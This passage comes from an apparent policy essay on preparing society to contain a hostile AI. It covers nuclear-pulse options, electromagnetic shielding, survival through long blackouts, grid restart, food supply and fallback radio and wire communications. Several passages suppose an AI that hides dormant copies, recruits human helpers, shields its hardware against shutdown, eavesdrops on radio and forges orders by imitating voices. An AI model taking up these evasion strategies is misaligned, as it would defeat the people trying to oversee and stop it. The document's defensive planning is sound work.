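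The relay results may differ because EPRI and the commission's contractor tested different relays. The contractor ran its tests in or before 2003, and EPRI didn't disclose which models it used, so outsiders can't tell whether newer relays are tougher or EPRI happened to choose tough ones. The task force concedes that some of EPRI's results agree with recent tests supported by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

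Its argument about blackouts is stronger. In August 2003, power lines touched overgrown trees, and the resulting failures left about 50 million people in North America without power. In EPRI's model, a nuclear pulse disrupts relays at thousands of points in the same grid, yet the grid loses only about 40% as much load as it did in 2003. That is hard to believe, even if the transformers survive.

Both sides have a stake in the answer. The utilities that fund EPRI would have to pay for stricter protection, and many of the critics have spent their careers working on defences against the pulse.

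Later work has narrowed the argument about transformers. In January 2021 the US Department of Energy recommended an E3 field of 25 volts per kilometre for present threats and 50 for possible future ones. EPRI's *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022) applied both to 11 possible locations, using 89 computer models of how transformers heat up. In the worst case, at 50 volts per kilometre, 8 transformers were at risk of damage. The older Los Alamos field peaks at only 35 volts per kilometre but put 49 at risk, because it covers a much larger area and changes direction over time. So the commission's higher peak of 85 volts per kilometre wouldn't necessarily mean more damage, but EPRI didn't test it and again assumed a single explosion.

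Other laboratories have been testing one component at a time. *Testing Protective Relays and Power Generation Control Systems to HEMP* (Rooney, Bollen and colleagues, 2020) examines relays and generator controls, and *EMP Testing of UL489 Circuit Breakers* (Bowman, Baca and Guttromson, 2022) looks for the level at which E1 damages breakers in power stations. Solar panels seem to hold up well. pv magazine's *What could happen to solar inverters in case of high altitude nuclear* (2024) reports that tests at Oak Ridge in 2020 found no observable loss, though the inverters that connect panels to the grid may need shielding and better grounding. A Sandia-led team is building a computer model of what a pulse would do to one large interconnected grid. The team's *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024) still describes the vulnerability of the US power grid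 as "not well known".

Both EPRI's view and its critics' view weigh against using the pulse on an AI. If EPRI is right, the grid would recover fairly soon and much of the AI's hardware would probably still work. If the critics are right, the pulse would do more harm to the AI but might also kill a large part of the population.

### RAND's four conditions

Vermeer argues that the option would make sense only if all of the following were true:

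1. The strongest fields would damage or disrupt enough of the electronics on which the AI depends.
2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
3. The pulse would do more harm to the AI's ability to reach its goals than to people's ability to survive and keep fighting.
4. Other nuclear powers would not respond with a massive nuclear attack.

He thinks the first can't be confirmed without setting off a real pulse. The second might hold for a short list of sites, but a worldwide attack would take hundreds of weapons.

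The third is very unlikely if the AI has prepared for the pulse. Vermeer mentions shielded robots and backups that the AI could restore itself from. Shielding is ordinary metalwork, so an AI with its own factories, as in case (d), could protect its equipment more thoroughly than most hospitals and waterworks protect theirs. After the pulse, the survivors would have to fight it without much of their own computing, communications and power.

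The fourth is the most dangerous to get wrong, because an American attempt to knock out the world's electronics would look to other governments like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer thinks that even partner nations might retaliate unless the United States had explained its intentions beforehand and they believed it. Having to persuade them first undermines HEMP's main advantage, which is that one country could act quickly without asking anyone. Governments that trusted each other enough to permit nuclear explosions over their territory could also agree to shut down their own data centers, which would be safer and much easier to reverse.

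The conditions also conflict with one another. More explosions would make the AI more likely to lose its hardware, but they would also do more damage to the people below and give other nuclear powers more reason to strike back. A pulse is unnecessary in case (a), because the owners can switch the machines off. In case (b) the copies might be anywhere, so the attack would have to be worldwide. If the AI had captured a nuclear-armed state, as it might in case (c), retaliation would be likely. The pulse might be worth the risk only in case (d), and then only if the AI had not shielded its equipment.

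### Shielding and surge protection

A defensive mobilization would therefore have little use for HEMP as a weapon, but protection against it could still be worth making. A government might use the pulse in desperation, or an AI that controlled a nuclear-armed state might use it against people. Protection could also be useful without an attack, because solar storms cause currents like those from E3 and surge protectors guard against lightning.

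*Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), from the US Department of Homeland Security's National Coordinating Center for Communications, sets out four levels of protection based on the longest acceptable outage for a service.

| Level | Acceptable outage | Main protection | Fuel or backup power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Days or longer | Lightning-grade surge protectors, with spare equipment unplugged and wrapped in foil | One week |
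| 2 | Hours | Surge protectors rated for the pulse, and optical fibre or shielded cables | One week, with protected backup power |
| 3 | Minutes | Shielded racks or rooms (30 dB) that meet international standards | 30 days |
| 4 | Seconds | Shielding of 80 dB that meets US military standards | More than 30 days |

By the decibel formula, 30 dB of shielding would reduce 50,000 volts per metre to about 1,600, and 80 dB would reduce it to 5. The guidelines put Level 3 at far less than 1% of a system's cost at many sites, and Level 4 at 1–5% of a new system's cost. For a new grid control room costing $20 million, that would be less than $200,000 for Level 3 and $200,000 to $1 million for Level 4. The specialists who made these estimates want more organisations to buy protection, and their figures assume that designers include it from the start. Adding it to an old building costs more. A shield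 also needs regular inspection, because a damaged door seal or a hole for a new cable can let the pulse in.

Owners can do much to protect existing buildings in stages. *EMP/HEMP Resilience* (2026), by the American telecommunications industry group ATIS, recommends fitting filters to incoming power and data lines, moving critical equipment towards the middle of the building and removing unused cable, which would pick up the pulse. It suggests spreading the cost over normal maintenance.

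EPRI has been trying out more thorough protection at 19 American substations, partly to get realistic costs. By November 2020, one project was finished and 14 others had reached the design stage. In the finished project, CenterPoint Energy in Houston put its relays in a shielded metal module and connected them to the outdoor equipment with optical fibre. The module withstood a test pulse of 50,000 volts per metre.

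Protecting against E3 requires different equipment, because neither shielded rooms nor small surge protectors keep its slow currents out of transformers. The National Interest's *Placing Speed to Power on a Firm Foundation* (2025) promotes a device called SolidGround, which automatically blocks these currents where they would enter a transformer from the ground. According to the article, several US government laboratories have validated it. The article is advocacy, so a utility would want to see the laboratories' results before ordering thousands of the devices.

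Spare relays are probably the most useful thing to stockpile. The task force estimates that the American grid has more than a million protective relays. If EPRI's estimates of 5% and 15% applied to all of them, the country would need 50,000 to 150,000 spares. That may be too many, since a disrupted relay sometimes needs only a reset, or too few if the commission's tests are more accurate. After a cyberattack, crews could also use the spares to replace networked relays whose software can no longer be trusted, since an intruder can't reach a relay that has been in a foil-lined box since before the emergency.

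Ordinary factories could make foil, boxes and basic surge protectors within weeks, but spare relays and shielded rooms would have to be in place beforehand. Fully protecting every building would waste money. Level 4 suits a few places where even a minute's interruption could kill people, such as nuclear plant controls and air traffic control. Level 3 could be the goal for grid control rooms, the power stations that would restart the grid, and the main waterworks. Most hospitals and local offices could start with Level 1 or 2. Large AI data centers shouldn't receive public money for this protection, since it would also shield a hostile AI running inside them.

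## Surviving a long blackout and the loss of networks

Switching off a country's power or networks might contain a hostile AI, but few leaders would order it if they expected many people to die. Gruetzemacher therefore counts food, medicines and backup power as part of the defence. He thinks such preparations could also deter an AI from attempting a takeover, because they would make the threat of a shutdown credible.

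### If the AI expects the shutdown

The point about leaders seems right, although leaders who think a shutdown is bearable are also more likely to order one by mistake. Deterrence is more doubtful, because it works only on an AI that weighs its chances and wouldn't lose much by waiting. Gruetzemacher himself suggests that an AI about to be replaced by a newer model might take large risks. Such an AI might even attack sooner if it saw a government stockpiling supplies.

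An AI that expected a shutdown would probably prepare for it. It might hide dormant copies, or get human helpers to store fuel for a few data centers. A copy on an unplugged disk can wait for years, whereas people need food and water every day. If a town has enough of something for *S* days and local production covers a fraction *g* of what people use, the stock lasts this many days:

S / (1 − g)

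A two-week stock of food lasts four weeks if local production covers half of what people eat, and 20 weeks if it covers 90%.

Finding every copy of the AI could easily take longer than that. Even OpenAI, searching only its own computers after the Hugging Face break-in, took nine days to find the last version still running. Defenders searching a whole country might need months, and no affordable stock of diesel would let people live without a grid for that long. Stocks should therefore cover the first few weeks, after which defenders would have to restore water, heating and hospital care without releasing the AI.

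### The order in which services fail

*What happens during a blackout* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2011), a study by the German parliament's technology office, examines a hypothetical power cut lasting at least two weeks across several German states. It works out how long each service's batteries, fuel and supplies would last.

| Time without power | What stops | What still works |
|---|---|---|
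| First hours | Landlines, most mobile phone service, electric trains, cash machines, card payments, petrol pumps, water on high ground | Battery radios, airports, and hospitals with generators |
| By the end of the first day | Most doctors' surgeries and pharmacies, many waterworks, ventilation in barns | Hospitals at reduced capacity, and vehicles with fuel in the tank |
| Days 2 to 7 | Government data networks, cold stores, most shops, banks, toilets | Emergency wells, and a few sites that still receive fuel |
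| Second week | Most medical care, unless help arrives from outside | Whatever the authorities can supply directly |

Most of these failures involve fuel. Petrol stations can't pump without electricity, so vehicles delivering food and medicine soon stop. Germany holds large oil reserves by law, mostly in above-ground tanks that can fill a road tanker by gravity. But Petermann and colleagues doubt the authorities could get the fuel to the right places in time, because many generators would need refilling at once and few of the people involved could phone one another.

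Losing the water supply causes a similar chain of problems. Without pumps, water reaches only places below a tank or a spring. Less water then flows through the sewers, so waste settles and blocks them, and the pumps that lift sewage often have no backup power. Disease becomes more likely. Fires also become more likely because people cook and light their homes with open flames, and firefighters have less water to put them out.

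Hospitals keep running longer than most other services, but they have to take in patients from nursing homes and dialysis centres that have closed. Insulin, blood products and dialysis fluids run short within the first week. By the end of that week, very large numbers of people are expected to suffer harm or die unless outside help arrives.

A 15-year-old study of how a long blackout would affect Germany concludes that it would be "almost impossible to prevent a collapse of society as a whole". That claim goes further than the study's evidence, since Germany had never had a comparable blackout. The study also calls the usual assumptions about panic and antisocial behaviour dubious. Germans now pay by card more often than when it was written, and many more homes have solar panels, although most of those panels shut down when the grid does.

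### Three real blackouts

The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 began when rapid voltage rises led power stations to disconnect one after another, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a page by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Carbon Brief's *What we do – and do not – know about the blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) reports that trains, traffic lights, cash machines, phones and internet access all failed. Restoring the main grid took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. The failures match the first row of the table, and the blackout ended before most of the failures in later rows could occur.

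Even this short blackout seems to have killed far more people than the authorities counted. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, used records from 2010 to 2024 to estimate how many people would have died without it, allowing for temperature, public holidays and the COVID-19 pandemic. Spain had about 167 more deaths than expected over three days (95% credible interval 28 to 300), whereas officials had confirmed seven. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half of the excess.

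Portugal had no clear increase in deaths after the blackout. Spain had none either over the full week, possibly because some of those who died were so frail that they would have died within days anyway. The weather was also mild. After a typhoon cut the power in Tokyo in 2019, deaths rose by about 11% over three days.

Officials in the two countries reported eight deaths, four of them from the kinds of fumes or fires that heaters, generators and candles can cause. A government that hands out generators should therefore include carbon monoxide alarms.

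Ukraine has endured power outages for much longer. Russian strikes on the grid made Kyiv's outages in the winter of 2025–26 three to four times as long as in earlier winters, according to Telegraph India's *Ukraine endures its bitterest winter as Russia targets heating and power*. Tanno and Tarasova-Markina (2026), in *‘We hope they will give us heat’*, report that residents had no electricity for an average of 9.5 hours a day in December. On January 10 the whole city lost power, heat and water. A day later, heating was back in about 85% of apartment buildings, but more than 1,000 buildings still had no heat.

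By early February Kyiv had power for only one and a half to two hours a day. *‘We must get through the next few days’* (Lister and Gak, 2026) describes a flat that had cooled to 3°C in a building that about half the residents had left. Cold was one of the worst problems in Kyiv, but the German study has no chapter on heating.

Services in Kyiv don't fail in a set order. Harasym (2026), in *A 20-kilogram scooter on the 12th floor*, analysed replies from 170 readers, some of whom had electricity but no running water or working lift. The readers volunteered to answer, so they may not be typical.

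Ukrainian society has not collapsed. Kyiv had some electricity on most days, and the country imported record amounts from its neighbours. Thousands of people gathered in schools and street shelters with generators to warm up and charge their phones. The attacks have continued into this winter. In November 2026 they cut off more than 203,000 families around Kyiv, and repairs took four days (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*). Deaths caused by these outages are hard to separate from other wartime deaths, so we can learn more from Ukraine about how people cope with blackouts than about how many die in them.

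Puerto Rico provides better evidence on deaths. Hurricane Maria knocked out the island's whole grid on September 20, 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. Kishore, Marqués and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households for *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018). By the end of December the average household had spent 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage. About a third of the deaths after the storm followed delayed or interrupted medical care.

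The survey estimated 4,645 extra deaths, with a range from 793 to 8,498. Researchers at George Washington University later used death records to estimate more precisely that there had been 2,975 extra deaths by February 2018. The official count had been 64.

The university's figure is about 0.09% of the island's population. At the same rate, a blackout lasting months across the United States would kill about 300,000 people. That is a thousandth of the toll former leaders of the EMP Commission feared, though they assumed a much more complete breakdown. Puerto Rico received fuel, food and repair crews from the mainland, while a country that shut down along with all its neighbours would have no such help. But the hurricane also wrecked homes and roads, which an orderly shutdown would leave intact. The estimate of 300,000 is therefore only a rough guide to the deaths leaders would have to consider.

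### When defenders choose the outage

In all three cases, people wanted the power back as soon as possible. Defenders who had switched it off to contain an AI would have to leave it off even when they could restore it. Gruetzemacher expects a contained AI might stay quiet, which would make an early restart very tempting.

A deliberate outage would also allow time to prepare. With a day's warning, waterworks could fill their tanks, banks could hand out cash, and hospitals could discharge patients who were well enough to leave. But a public warning would reach the AI too, so households and hospitals should keep their supplies topped up all the time. Regular drills would help by making it harder for an AI to tell real preparations from practice.

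The defenders could also choose the season, if the AI gave them time. A shutdown in April would be far easier to survive than one in January. Gruetzemacher notes that gas supplies could be particularly vulnerable during midwinter in cold countries.

The order of the cuts matters even more. Defenders could disconnect the large data centers first, then the networks, and cut power to homes only if that failed. They could restore services in roughly the reverse order because, as Gruetzemacher points out, power can return while the networks stay off. Copies of the AI on home computers might then restart, but they would have trouble coordinating or spreading.

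A country could probably last for months without networks, but only if it still had power. Pumps, fridges and hospital wards would work, but shops couldn't take cards and suppliers wouldn't know what to send them. Gruetzemacher expects that even a few days without digital systems could cause severe shortages. Warehouses could reduce these shortages by sending each town a standard daily load based on its population, instead of waiting for orders.

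Local grids would help if the national grid failed. Petermann and colleagues suggest that key public services should then be able to draw on nearby generators, preferably renewable ones. They think this is more promising in the long term than adding diesel generators, which would all depend on the same fuel supply. A town might power its waterworks, hospital, bakery and cold store from solar panels, batteries and a small hydroelectric plant. The controls would have to work without any outside network, and crews would need to know how to operate them by hand.

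Fuel in a nuclear power station gives off heat long after the reactor stops, and the cooling pumps normally run on electricity from the grid. American plants keep about seven days of diesel for their emergency generators. A longer national shutdown would therefore have to leave the power lines to these plants switched on, or guarantee their diesel deliveries ahead of almost everything else.

### Restarting the grid and replacing transformers

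Most power stations need electricity to start, because it runs their pumps, fans and controls. After a complete shutdown, engineers have to carry out a black start:

1. A station that can start by itself begins generating. This is usually a hydroelectric dam or a gas turbine with its own batteries or diesel engine.
2. Engineers connect it to a larger power station, which uses the supply to start its own equipment.
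3. They reconnect customers in small blocks. Generation and demand have to stay nearly equal, or the stations disconnect again.
4. Several of these "islands" grow separately. Engineers join two of them once their voltage and frequency match and their cycles line up.

Power Peak Digest reports that three hours after its blackout began, Spain had eight electrical islands (separately powered sections of the grid) running, although some early attempts failed. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* adds that some of the stations meant for a black start, which is a restart without outside power, did not start, and that several grid operators had trouble communicating with large customers. Digital Substation's account of the official investigation calls for mandatory tests every three years.

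Customers' appliances may also overload the grid after an outage, because fridges, heaters and boilers all switch on together. The Kyiv grid company asks residents to turn on appliances gradually over the first half hour, according to UA.NEWS's *DTEK Explains the Increase in Power Outages in Kyiv*.

A grid that had been off for weeks would be harder to restart than Spain's. Substations operate their switches with batteries that often last less than a day. Crews would need radios, and small generators to keep the batteries charged throughout the shutdown.

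Transformers change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances and then supply homes. The largest weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put the average wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks (about two and a half years) for large transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid.

An orderly shutdown shouldn't damage transformers, so most would need no replacement. Spares would be needed if an AI, a war or the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion destroyed some. EPRI's worst case for a single nuclear explosion put 49 American transformers at risk, which suggests a national reserve of dozens. The spares would have to suit several voltages, because a transformer built for one substation may not work in another. Physical protection is also worth buying, as Mukhina reports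 that only a third of Ukraine's transformers have shields against strikes.

### Feeding people if the infrastructure stays off

For the first few weeks, people could eat existing food. If factories stayed shut past a harvest or two, people would have to grow food with much less diesel, fertiliser and pesticide.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates how a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure would affect yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. It uses a statistical model of how yields depend on the industrial products farmers use. In the first year, when farmers ration their remaining supplies of these products, yields fall by 15–37%, depending on the crop. Once the supplies run out, the loss reaches 35–48%. Some areas of Europe, Asia and the Americas could lose up to 75%. Most African countries lose less because their farms use fewer industrial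 products.

These estimates may be optimistic, because a farmer who suddenly loses a tractor may have none of the tools, animals and skills of a farmer who has always worked without one. The model can't fully capture that difference.

Such losses would also reduce food imports. Jehn and colleagues (2025), in *Food Trade Disruption after Global Catastrophes*, modeled the effect on trade in the same four crops, which provide about 60% of the world's calories. In the model, most countries lost between a quarter and half of their imports because exporting countries harvested less. A shutdown that also closed ports would reduce imports further.

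David Denkenberger, who worked on both studies, is more hopeful about survival. In *Feeding Everyone if Industry Is Disabled* (2016), he and his colleagues argued that people could make up for much of the loss by eating crops that now go to animals and biofuel. They also proposed reducing waste, farming more land and planting high-calorie crops such as potatoes.

Cassidy and colleagues estimated in *Redefining Agricultural Yields* (2013) that people directly eat about 55% of the calories in the world's crops, while animals and industry use the rest. By a rough calculation, if all harvests fell by 48%, the remaining 52% would nearly match what people eat directly now.

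But that would hold only if governments quickly reduced livestock herds, moved the grain to where people needed it, kept mills running and had the legal power to ration food. Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on this research. The most useful products would be hand tools, seed, small mills and fertiliser, along with fuel reserved for the harvest.

### What a town of 100,000 would need

Relief organisations commonly use 15 litres of water per person per day as a minimum for drinking, cooking and washing. For 100,000 people that comes to 1.5 million litres, or 1,500 cubic metres. The energy needed to pump it is

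E = m × g × h / η

where *m* is the mass of the water, *g* is gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), *h* is the height and *η* is the efficiency of the pumping system. Lifting 1.5 million kilograms by 50 metres at 50% efficiency takes about 409 kilowatt-hours. A small diesel generator that burns 0.35 litres per kilowatt-hour would use about 143 litres.

The usual relief ration is 2,100 kilocalories a day. Grain and dried beans contain about 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, so each person needs 0.6 kilograms a day and the town needs 60 tonnes a day. The table's other assumptions are two litres of boiling water per person per day for cooking, gas stoves that are 50% efficient, and 300 kilowatts for the hospital's essential equipment.

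| Need | Each day | For 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 1,500 cubic metres | 45,000 cubic metres |
| Food | 60 tonnes | 1,800 tonnes |
| Diesel for pumping water | 143 litres | 4,300 litres |
| Chlorine, at 2 milligrams per litre | 3 kilograms | 90 kilograms |
| Bottled gas for cooking | 3 tonnes | 90 tonnes |
| Diesel for the hospital | 1,900 litres | 58,000 litres |

Pumping water takes very little fuel. The diesel that a 100-megawatt data center burns in one day on generators would pump this town's minimum supply for 12 years. Trucks would be a poor substitute for pipes, since the town's minimum of 1,500 cubic metres a day would fill 50 large tankers. Even two hours of power a day, as in Kyiv, would refill the tanks if the town's pumps had a combined power of about 200 kilowatts.

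Real towns would need more because pipes leak, some homes stand on hills, and 15 litres a day leaves little for flushing toilets. Pumping in water also wouldn't help much if the sewers were blocked, so towns would need portable toilets and backup power for their sewage pumps.

Heating would use far more fuel than everything in the table. If 40,000 homes each needed an average of only 2 kilowatts to stay habitable in winter, the town would burn about 190,000 litres of heating oil a day. Few governments could store enough to last long. In a severe winter most people would have to share a few heated buildings, as many did in Kyiv.

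A country of 100 million would need a thousand times the amounts in the table. For 30 days, that means 1.8 million tonnes of food and about 63 million litres of diesel for water and hospitals. Large grain-producing countries already have that much food, but much of it is in the wrong places or needs milling.

### What to produce

The table lists the main products and when they would have to be ready.

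| Product | What it would do | When to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | Run waterworks, hospitals, sewage pumps and selected petrol stations | Beforehand, with more during a long shutdown |
| Fuel, tankers and hand pumps | Keep generators and delivery trucks running | Beforehand |
| Water pumps and spare parts | Replace failed pumps and fill tanks quickly | Beforehand |
| Chlorine, filters and test kits | Make water safe to drink | Beforehand, replacing old stock regularly |
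| Dry and canned food | Feed people until deliveries resume | Beforehand, in local stores |
| Insulin, dialysis supplies and other medicines | Keep patients alive when pharmacies close | Beforehand, replacing old stock regularly |
| Banknotes and coins | Let people buy things without cards | Beforehand |
| Stoves, sleeping bags and carbon monoxide alarms | Keep people warm safely | Partly during the shutdown |
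| Large transformers | Replace destroyed ones | Two to three years beforehand |

Local supplies matter as much as total quantities. Petermann and colleagues suggest equipping one food shop for every 10,000 people to stay open in a disaster. Our town would have ten, each with a generator and a priority claim on fuel. They also recommend backup power at selected petrol stations, so that the authorities would not have to deliver fuel to every ambulance.

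Medicines are harder to store because many expire within a few years. Hospitals and pharmacies could keep larger stocks and use the oldest first. A town of this size in a rich country has roughly 100 people on dialysis, most of whom need treatment three times a week and could die within a week or two without it. Evacuating them early to a hospital with reliable power and water would be safer than keeping every small clinic open. They would need to take printed medical records with them.

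The Dutch central bank advises keeping about €70 in cash per adult for the first three days of an emergency. At that rate for every resident, including children, the town would need only €7 million, which would take up very little space. Small notes would be the most useful, since shops without working tills might struggle to give change.

If money is short, water pumps, hospital generators and dry food are a sensible place to start, because the amounts needed are modest and people soon die without them. At $600 a tonne, a month's food for the town would cost about $1.1 million, or $11 a person, before storage and transport. Transformers can be a lower priority if the defenders plan an orderly shutdown, but a government that wants any spares has to order them before the other items.

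## Communicating without digital networks

Fuel, food and repair crews are of little use if nobody can direct them. A long blackout would disable most phones within hours, and even if the power stayed on, an AI might read or change messages sent over the remaining networks. Defenders could fall back on field telephones, HF radio, local voice radio, broadcasts and couriers, all of which armies used in the Second World War.

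### Field telephones and wire

A field telephone runs on two torch batteries. Speech varies the current, a pair of thin wires carries it to the other phone, and the earpiece there turns it back into sound. Turning a crank rings the bell at the far end. The American TA-312, a 1950s design, works over roughly 35 km of dry wire or 20 km of wet wire. Some field telephones need no battery because the speaker's voice generates the current, but they have a shorter range.

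If there are more than two phones, an operator at a small switchboard connects the lines by hand. Military field wire weighs about 13.5 kg per kilometre, so a small truck can carry enough for a town. Each line carries one conversation at a time. An order of 200 characters takes about two minutes if the sender reads it slowly and the recipient writes it down and reads it back, so one line could carry at most 720 such orders a day.

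Cars, fires and shells break the wire, and someone has to keep repairing it. But jamming doesn't affect it, and an eavesdropper normally has to find the wire and attach something to it. (In the First World War, armies saved wire by using the ground as the return path, until they found that the enemy could pick up their conversations from the soil hundreds of metres away.)

Ukrainian and Russian troops have both gone back to wired field telephones in places where a radio signal would attract drones or artillery. One common model is the Soviet TA-57, which dates from 1957. This is good evidence that wire works at the front, but weak evidence that it could serve a whole headquarters, because neither army has published how much of its traffic goes by wire.

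### The end of the copper telephone network

Telephone companies have already buried a lot of suitable wire. A traditional landline is a pair of copper wires between a building and the local exchange, and batteries at the exchange power the phone. Exchanges have been computerized for decades, so an AI could interfere with ordinary calls. But a technician can connect two buildings directly by joining their pairs by hand inside the exchange. With a field telephone at each end, that line needs no software or mains power. Optical fibre can't do this because it needs powered electronics at both ends.

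The United States is quickly losing its copper telephone lines. It had 102 million traditional lines in mid-2012, according to Telecompetitor. The Federal Communications Commission's *Voice Telephone Services* (2026) counts 27.2 million in June 2022 and 15.0 million in June 2025, of which only 11.3 million still ran over copper to the customer. If the total number of traditional lines keeps falling by 18% a year, about 5.6 million will be left in mid-2030.

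In March 2026 the FCC made it easier for companies to retire copper lines and claimed the power to override states that try to prevent it. The FCC argues in *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026) that newer networks are more reliable, because copper is more prone to flood damage and theft. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026) also cites the cost of maintaining copper lines, which is about $6 billion a year for one provider. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Approved to Discontinue Service at More Than 30% of Copper Footprint* (2026), AT&T already had approval to start retiring more than 30% of its copper footprint outside California and wants to retire much of the rest by the end of 2029.

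*California Mulling its Options After FCC Partially Blocks State Copper Rules* (Neenan, 2026) reports that on November 20 the FCC overruled California's resistance and let AT&T go ahead with ending copper landline service at 360 exchanges. These serve about 184,000 homes and 15,000 businesses. The state had already sued over the March order, and the challengers' first briefs are due on December 8. AT&T plans to begin ending the service on or after June 1, 2027, according to myMotherLode's *FCC Sides With AT&T On Phasing Out California's Copper Landline Infrastructure*. The state regulator is worried about wildfires and power cuts, during which copper lines often keep working after mobile and internet service fails.

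Britain is further along. Openreach, which runs most of its telephone lines, will close the old network on January 31, 2027, and says it will not extend the deadline. About a million copper-based lines were still active in November 2026, according to ITPro's *Time is running out to switch to digital phone lines*. ITPro's *Openreach issues last-ditch warning over legacy business lines* reports that about 44,000 older business services were also still in use, many of them in hospitals, local authorities and emergency services. The fire service had to find and move more than 5,000 lines, including some that its control rooms used for emergency calls.

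The FCC is probably right that fibre withstands floods better than copper, but it is comparing complete telephone services. Defenders facing a hostile AI would mainly want the copper wire itself. Keeping a few copper pairs between each town's hospital, waterworks, police station and town hall would cost far less than maintaining a line to every home. Someone has to decide to keep them before contractors pull out the cables for their scrap value.

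### How HF radio reaches past the horizon

Wire is impractical between distant cities unless it is already in the ground. HF (shortwave) radio uses frequencies from 3 to 30 megahertz and can cross a continent with no equipment between the two stations.

Sunlight knocks electrons loose from the thin gas of the upper atmosphere. These free electrons bend radio waves, and if the frequency is low enough, a wave curves all the way back to the ground. The highest frequency that returns when a station transmits straight up is about

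f = 9√N

where *N* is the number of free electrons per cubic metre and *f* is in hertz. By day *N* might be 10^12, which gives 9 MHz. At night many of the electrons rejoin their atoms. If *N* drops to 10^11, the limit falls to about 2.8 MHz.

A wave that meets the layer at a slant needs less bending, so higher frequencies come back too. If the wave arrives at an angle φ from the vertical, the limit becomes

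f / cos φ

For two stations about 2,000 km apart, φ is around 70 degrees, which puts the limit at 26 MHz by day and 8 MHz by night. A 14 MHz signal that reaches the other station at noon would pass into space at midnight.

Low frequencies have the opposite problem, because a lower layer of the atmosphere absorbs them in daylight and disappears after sunset. Operators therefore need to agree in advance on a printed schedule with at least one day frequency and one night frequency for each link. The best frequencies also change with the seasons and the 11-year sunspot cycle, and a solar flare can block HF on the sunlit side of the Earth for an hour or more.

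A radio signal reflected once off the ionosphere can travel up to about 4,000 km. There may be a silent zone between the transmitter's local range and the place where the signal returns to the ground, so a station can be audible in another country but not in the next town. Operators avoid this by using a lower frequency and a wire antenna close to the ground, which sends the signal almost straight up. It comes down over an area a few hundred kilometres across, including behind mountains. This would suit links between towns and a regional capital.

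A typical station has a 100-watt radio, a 12-volt battery and a wire antenna, about 29 metres long for 5 MHz. If the radio draws 20 amps when transmitting and 1 amp when listening, and transmits a tenth of the time, it uses about 70 ampere-hours a day, roughly the capacity of a large car battery. A small generator could replace that charge with about a third of a litre of diesel.

### How many orders fit on one channel

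An order of 200 characters, at 8 bits a character, contains 1,600 bits. The slowest and sturdiest of the standard military HF data modes sends 75 bits a second, so the order takes

1,600 / 75 = 21.3 seconds

The channel can carry about 4,050 such orders a day if it is never idle. The table compares this with other ways of using the same channel.

| Method | Time per order | Most orders in a day |
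|---|---|---|
| Data at 9,600 bits a second, in very good conditions | 0.17 seconds | 518,400 |
| Data at 75 bits a second | 21 seconds | 4,050 |
| Morse code at 20 words a minute | 100 seconds | 864 |
| Voice, with the order read back | 2 minutes | 720 |

Real totals would be much lower, because stations have to call each other, acknowledge messages and repeat the parts that didn't get through.

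Even the full 4,050 messages a day is tiny by modern standards. A ministry with 5,000 staff who each send 40 emails a day would produce 200,000 emails, and one channel at 75 bits a second could carry only 2% of them, even if staff cut every email to 200 characters. The channel moves 810 kilobytes a day, which is about 11 ordinary emails at 75 kilobytes each, or less than one photo from a phone. A military headquarters would have to give up even more, since a single drone video at 2 million bits a second needs as much capacity as 27,000 of these channels.

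A ministry could still govern by HF radio, but only if it stopped asking for routine reports and let local officials make most decisions. It would send orders such as "release 40 tonnes of grain to the hospital district" without the supporting spreadsheets. Offices that had already assigned short code numbers to standard messages could send several times as many messages a day.

### Eavesdropping, jamming and false orders

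Anyone with a receiver in the right place can hear an HF transmission, and receivers in several places can locate the transmitter, often to within tens of kilometres. Eavesdroppers used to need trained people to listen, which limited how many channels they could monitor. An AI could transcribe every channel at once. It might not need its own antennas, because hobbyists have connected hundreds of HF receivers to the internet. Shutting down the internet would therefore make it harder for the AI to listen.

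Codes can hide what a message says. With a one-time pad, the sender combines each letter with a random letter from a sheet. Only the sender and recipient have copies of the sheet, and both destroy them afterwards. This can be done with pencil and paper, but would take several minutes per order. American rules forbid amateur radio operators from sending messages coded to hide their meaning, so the government would need to waive those rules.

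Jamming one known HF channel is fairly easy, but jamming the whole band across a country would take many powerful transmitters, which the defenders could locate. An AI without robots or helpers would have to find suitable transmitters that it could control remotely. Sending false messages would be easier, since an AI can imitate a familiar voice. Operators would therefore need an agreed way to prove that an order was genuine.

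### SHARES, amateurs and military fallback plans

The largest civilian HF network of this kind in the United States is SHARES, short for Shared Resources, which backs up landlines and other normal systems. It dates from September 20, 1988, according to The Spectrum Monitor (2018). Members use HF radios that governments, infrastructure companies and disaster-response organisations already own, according to *SHARES Program Information* from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. If a station can't reach the recipient, other stations relay the message until it gets through.

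SHARES has had more than 1,400 stations from 104 organisations, in all 50 states and at 23 places overseas. The Minnesota Department of Health lists about 200 channels and nearly 500 participating emergency staff, and says members can transmit at any hour without waiting for anyone to activate the network. These counts may be out of date, but if they are roughly right, there are almost three stations for each staff member, so trained people may be scarcer than radios.

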